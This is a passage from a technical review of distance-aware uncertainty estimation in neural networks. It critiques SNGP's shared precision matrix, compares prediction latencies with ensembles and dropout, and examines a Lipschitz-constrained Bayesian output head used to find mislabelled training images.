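Sharing one matrix among all classes, as SNGP does on ImageNet, changes the variance of each logit. A separate matrix for class k gives each training image a weight of p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the predicted probability of that class. The shared matrix calculates one weight per image from its highest predicted probability and uses it for every class. If an image has probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, its separate weights are 0.09, 0.082 and 0.0099, but its shared weight is 0.09.

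Sharing one precision matrix across classes gives a lower bound on the covariance for each class, although Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The most likely class always has the largest value of p(1 − p), so the shared matrix gives every image at least as much weight as a separate matrix for any class would. Higher precision means lower variance, so sharing makes the model look more certain.

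The difference can be large with many classes. Suppose the network gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.99 for the correct breed and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 999 classes. The photograph then counts about a thousand times as much towards the variance of the "teapot" logit as it would with separate matrices. Sharing a matrix may do little harm to OOD detection, which looks for inputs far from all the training data. But it approximates the uncertainty about each class less accurately, though tuning the kernel amplitude can partly correct the overall scale.

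### Measured prediction times

In 2020 Liu and colleagues measured how long each method took to process one example. The times are in milliseconds:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
| Spectral normalization only | 5.20 | 6.20 | 17.36 |
| GP layer only | 5.58 | 6.82 | 18.93 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| DUQ | 8.68 | 6.51 | 15.60 |
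| Dropout, ten passes | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
| Ensemble of ten | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP took between 33 and 67 per cent longer than an ordinary network, which does not quite match the paper's claim that SNGP maintains a single network's latency. The ensemble took five to six times as long as SNGP. An ensemble with the more usual five members would probably take about half that time. Users with several processors could run the members in parallel, but the total computation would still grow with the number of members.

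Some of the differences between the single networks probably come from the software or the timing. The ordinary network took 1.29 milliseconds longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the only change CIFAR-100 requires is a slightly larger output layer. That difference is as large as the time spectral normalization appears to add on CIFAR-10.

The slowdown on CLINC is even harder to explain by the added arithmetic. According to the 2022 paper, spectral normalization applied to only one layer of BERT, which holds about 0.6 million of the network's 110 million weights, yet prediction took two thirds longer. Perhaps the software repeated the normalization for every prediction, which is unnecessary because the weights no longer change after training. Storing the normalized weights should let a constrained network run as fast as an unconstrained one.

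A deep ensemble's extra computation is easier to justify for detecting clearly unfamiliar images than for withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. The benchmark in *probly* compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and three runs per method. An ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, in which a model withholds its least certain answers, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting images from iNaturalist and from Textures, a collection of surface photographs.

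In the same benchmark, PostNet, a predecessor of NatPN that estimates the density of each class's features, did worse than the ordinary network at selective prediction and was among the worst methods at OOD detection. This suggests that density scores may not scale well, but it is only indirect evidence about DDU and SNGP because PostNet differs from both.

### Constraining only the head of a pretrained transformer

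Spectral normalization is difficult to add to an already trained network. If a layer has a spectral norm of 10, a bound of 0.95 shrinks its weights by more than a factor of ten. Later layers then receive much smaller values than they did in training, and the network needs further training to recover.

In the CLINC experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the chatbot requests. They normalized only the pooler, a dense layer that processes the vector representing the whole sentence, and left the transformer blocks unconstrained. They judged that BERT already preserved distances well because of its pretraining, largely on predicting hidden words, and warned that constraining the blocks might harm accuracy and calibration.

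On CLINC, adding spectral normalization alongside SNGP's GP layer improved OOD detection. The bi-Lipschitz theorem for residual blocks cannot explain that gain, because the constraint applied to BERT's pooler and not to its residual blocks. The pooler has no shortcut connection, so spectral normalization gives only an upper bound there. Ordinary regularization is a more plausible explanation, though the bound may also have kept the features at a scale that suited the kernel.

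Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, also constrain only the head. They replace the output layer of ViT-small, a pretrained image transformer, with two layers separated by a ReLU. Each weight in the new layers has a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the spectral norm of each layer by power iteration.
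2. Divide the means and standard deviations of its weights by that estimate, which limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to about 1.
3. For each image, draw 50 sets of weights and compute the class probabilities with each set.
4. Use the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability as the uncertainty score.

The 50 draws need not add much computation, because the transformer is not random and can compute an image's features once for all of them. With 384 features and a hidden layer of the same width, 50 passes through the head take about 7.5 million multiplications, compared with more than four billion for the transformer.

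The bound is less strict than the paper's term "hard" implies, because a Gaussian distribution has no largest value and no fixed rescaling can limit the norm of every draw. More importantly, the head has no lower bound, and Schäfer and colleagues assume that pretraining has kept the transformer's features from collapsing. Broad pretraining makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, and fine-tuning on a narrow task could still cause collapse.

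Schäfer and colleagues also expect the variation between draws to increase with distance from the training data. But their layers have no offsets, so an input whose features are all zero produces zero logits in every draw. Its uncertainty score is therefore zero, no matter how far its features are from those of the training data. As with the linear output layer on appended inputs, the score can depend on distance from the origin instead of from the training data.

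The experiments used four datasets of brain scans, tissue images, magnetic tiles and steel surfaces, each with 1,069 to 5,712 training images and four to eight classes. The main task was to find incorrect training labels. When 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, combining the head's uncertainty with a nearest-neighbour score found more than 93 per cent of the errors, an improvement of more than 7 per cent over nearest-neighbour methods.

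Schäfer and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for a nearest-neighbour score. They gave images the labels of similar images from other classes, and judged similarity with the same kind of ResNet-50 features that the score used, so an incorrect label could agree with the labels of nearby images. The result supports using the method to check labels, but finding a mislabelled familiar image is a different task from detecting an unfamiliar one.

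ResNet-50, BERT and ViT-small have between about 20 and 110 million weights, so these experiments don't show how distance-aware training would work in models with billions. Power iteration would add little computation, because its share of the arithmetic falls as the batch grows. With a million tokens per training step, it would be about one part in a million. Choosing c would take much more computation, because each value would need its own pretraining run. Whatever the value of c, capping the weight matrices would not by itself bound the attention layers.
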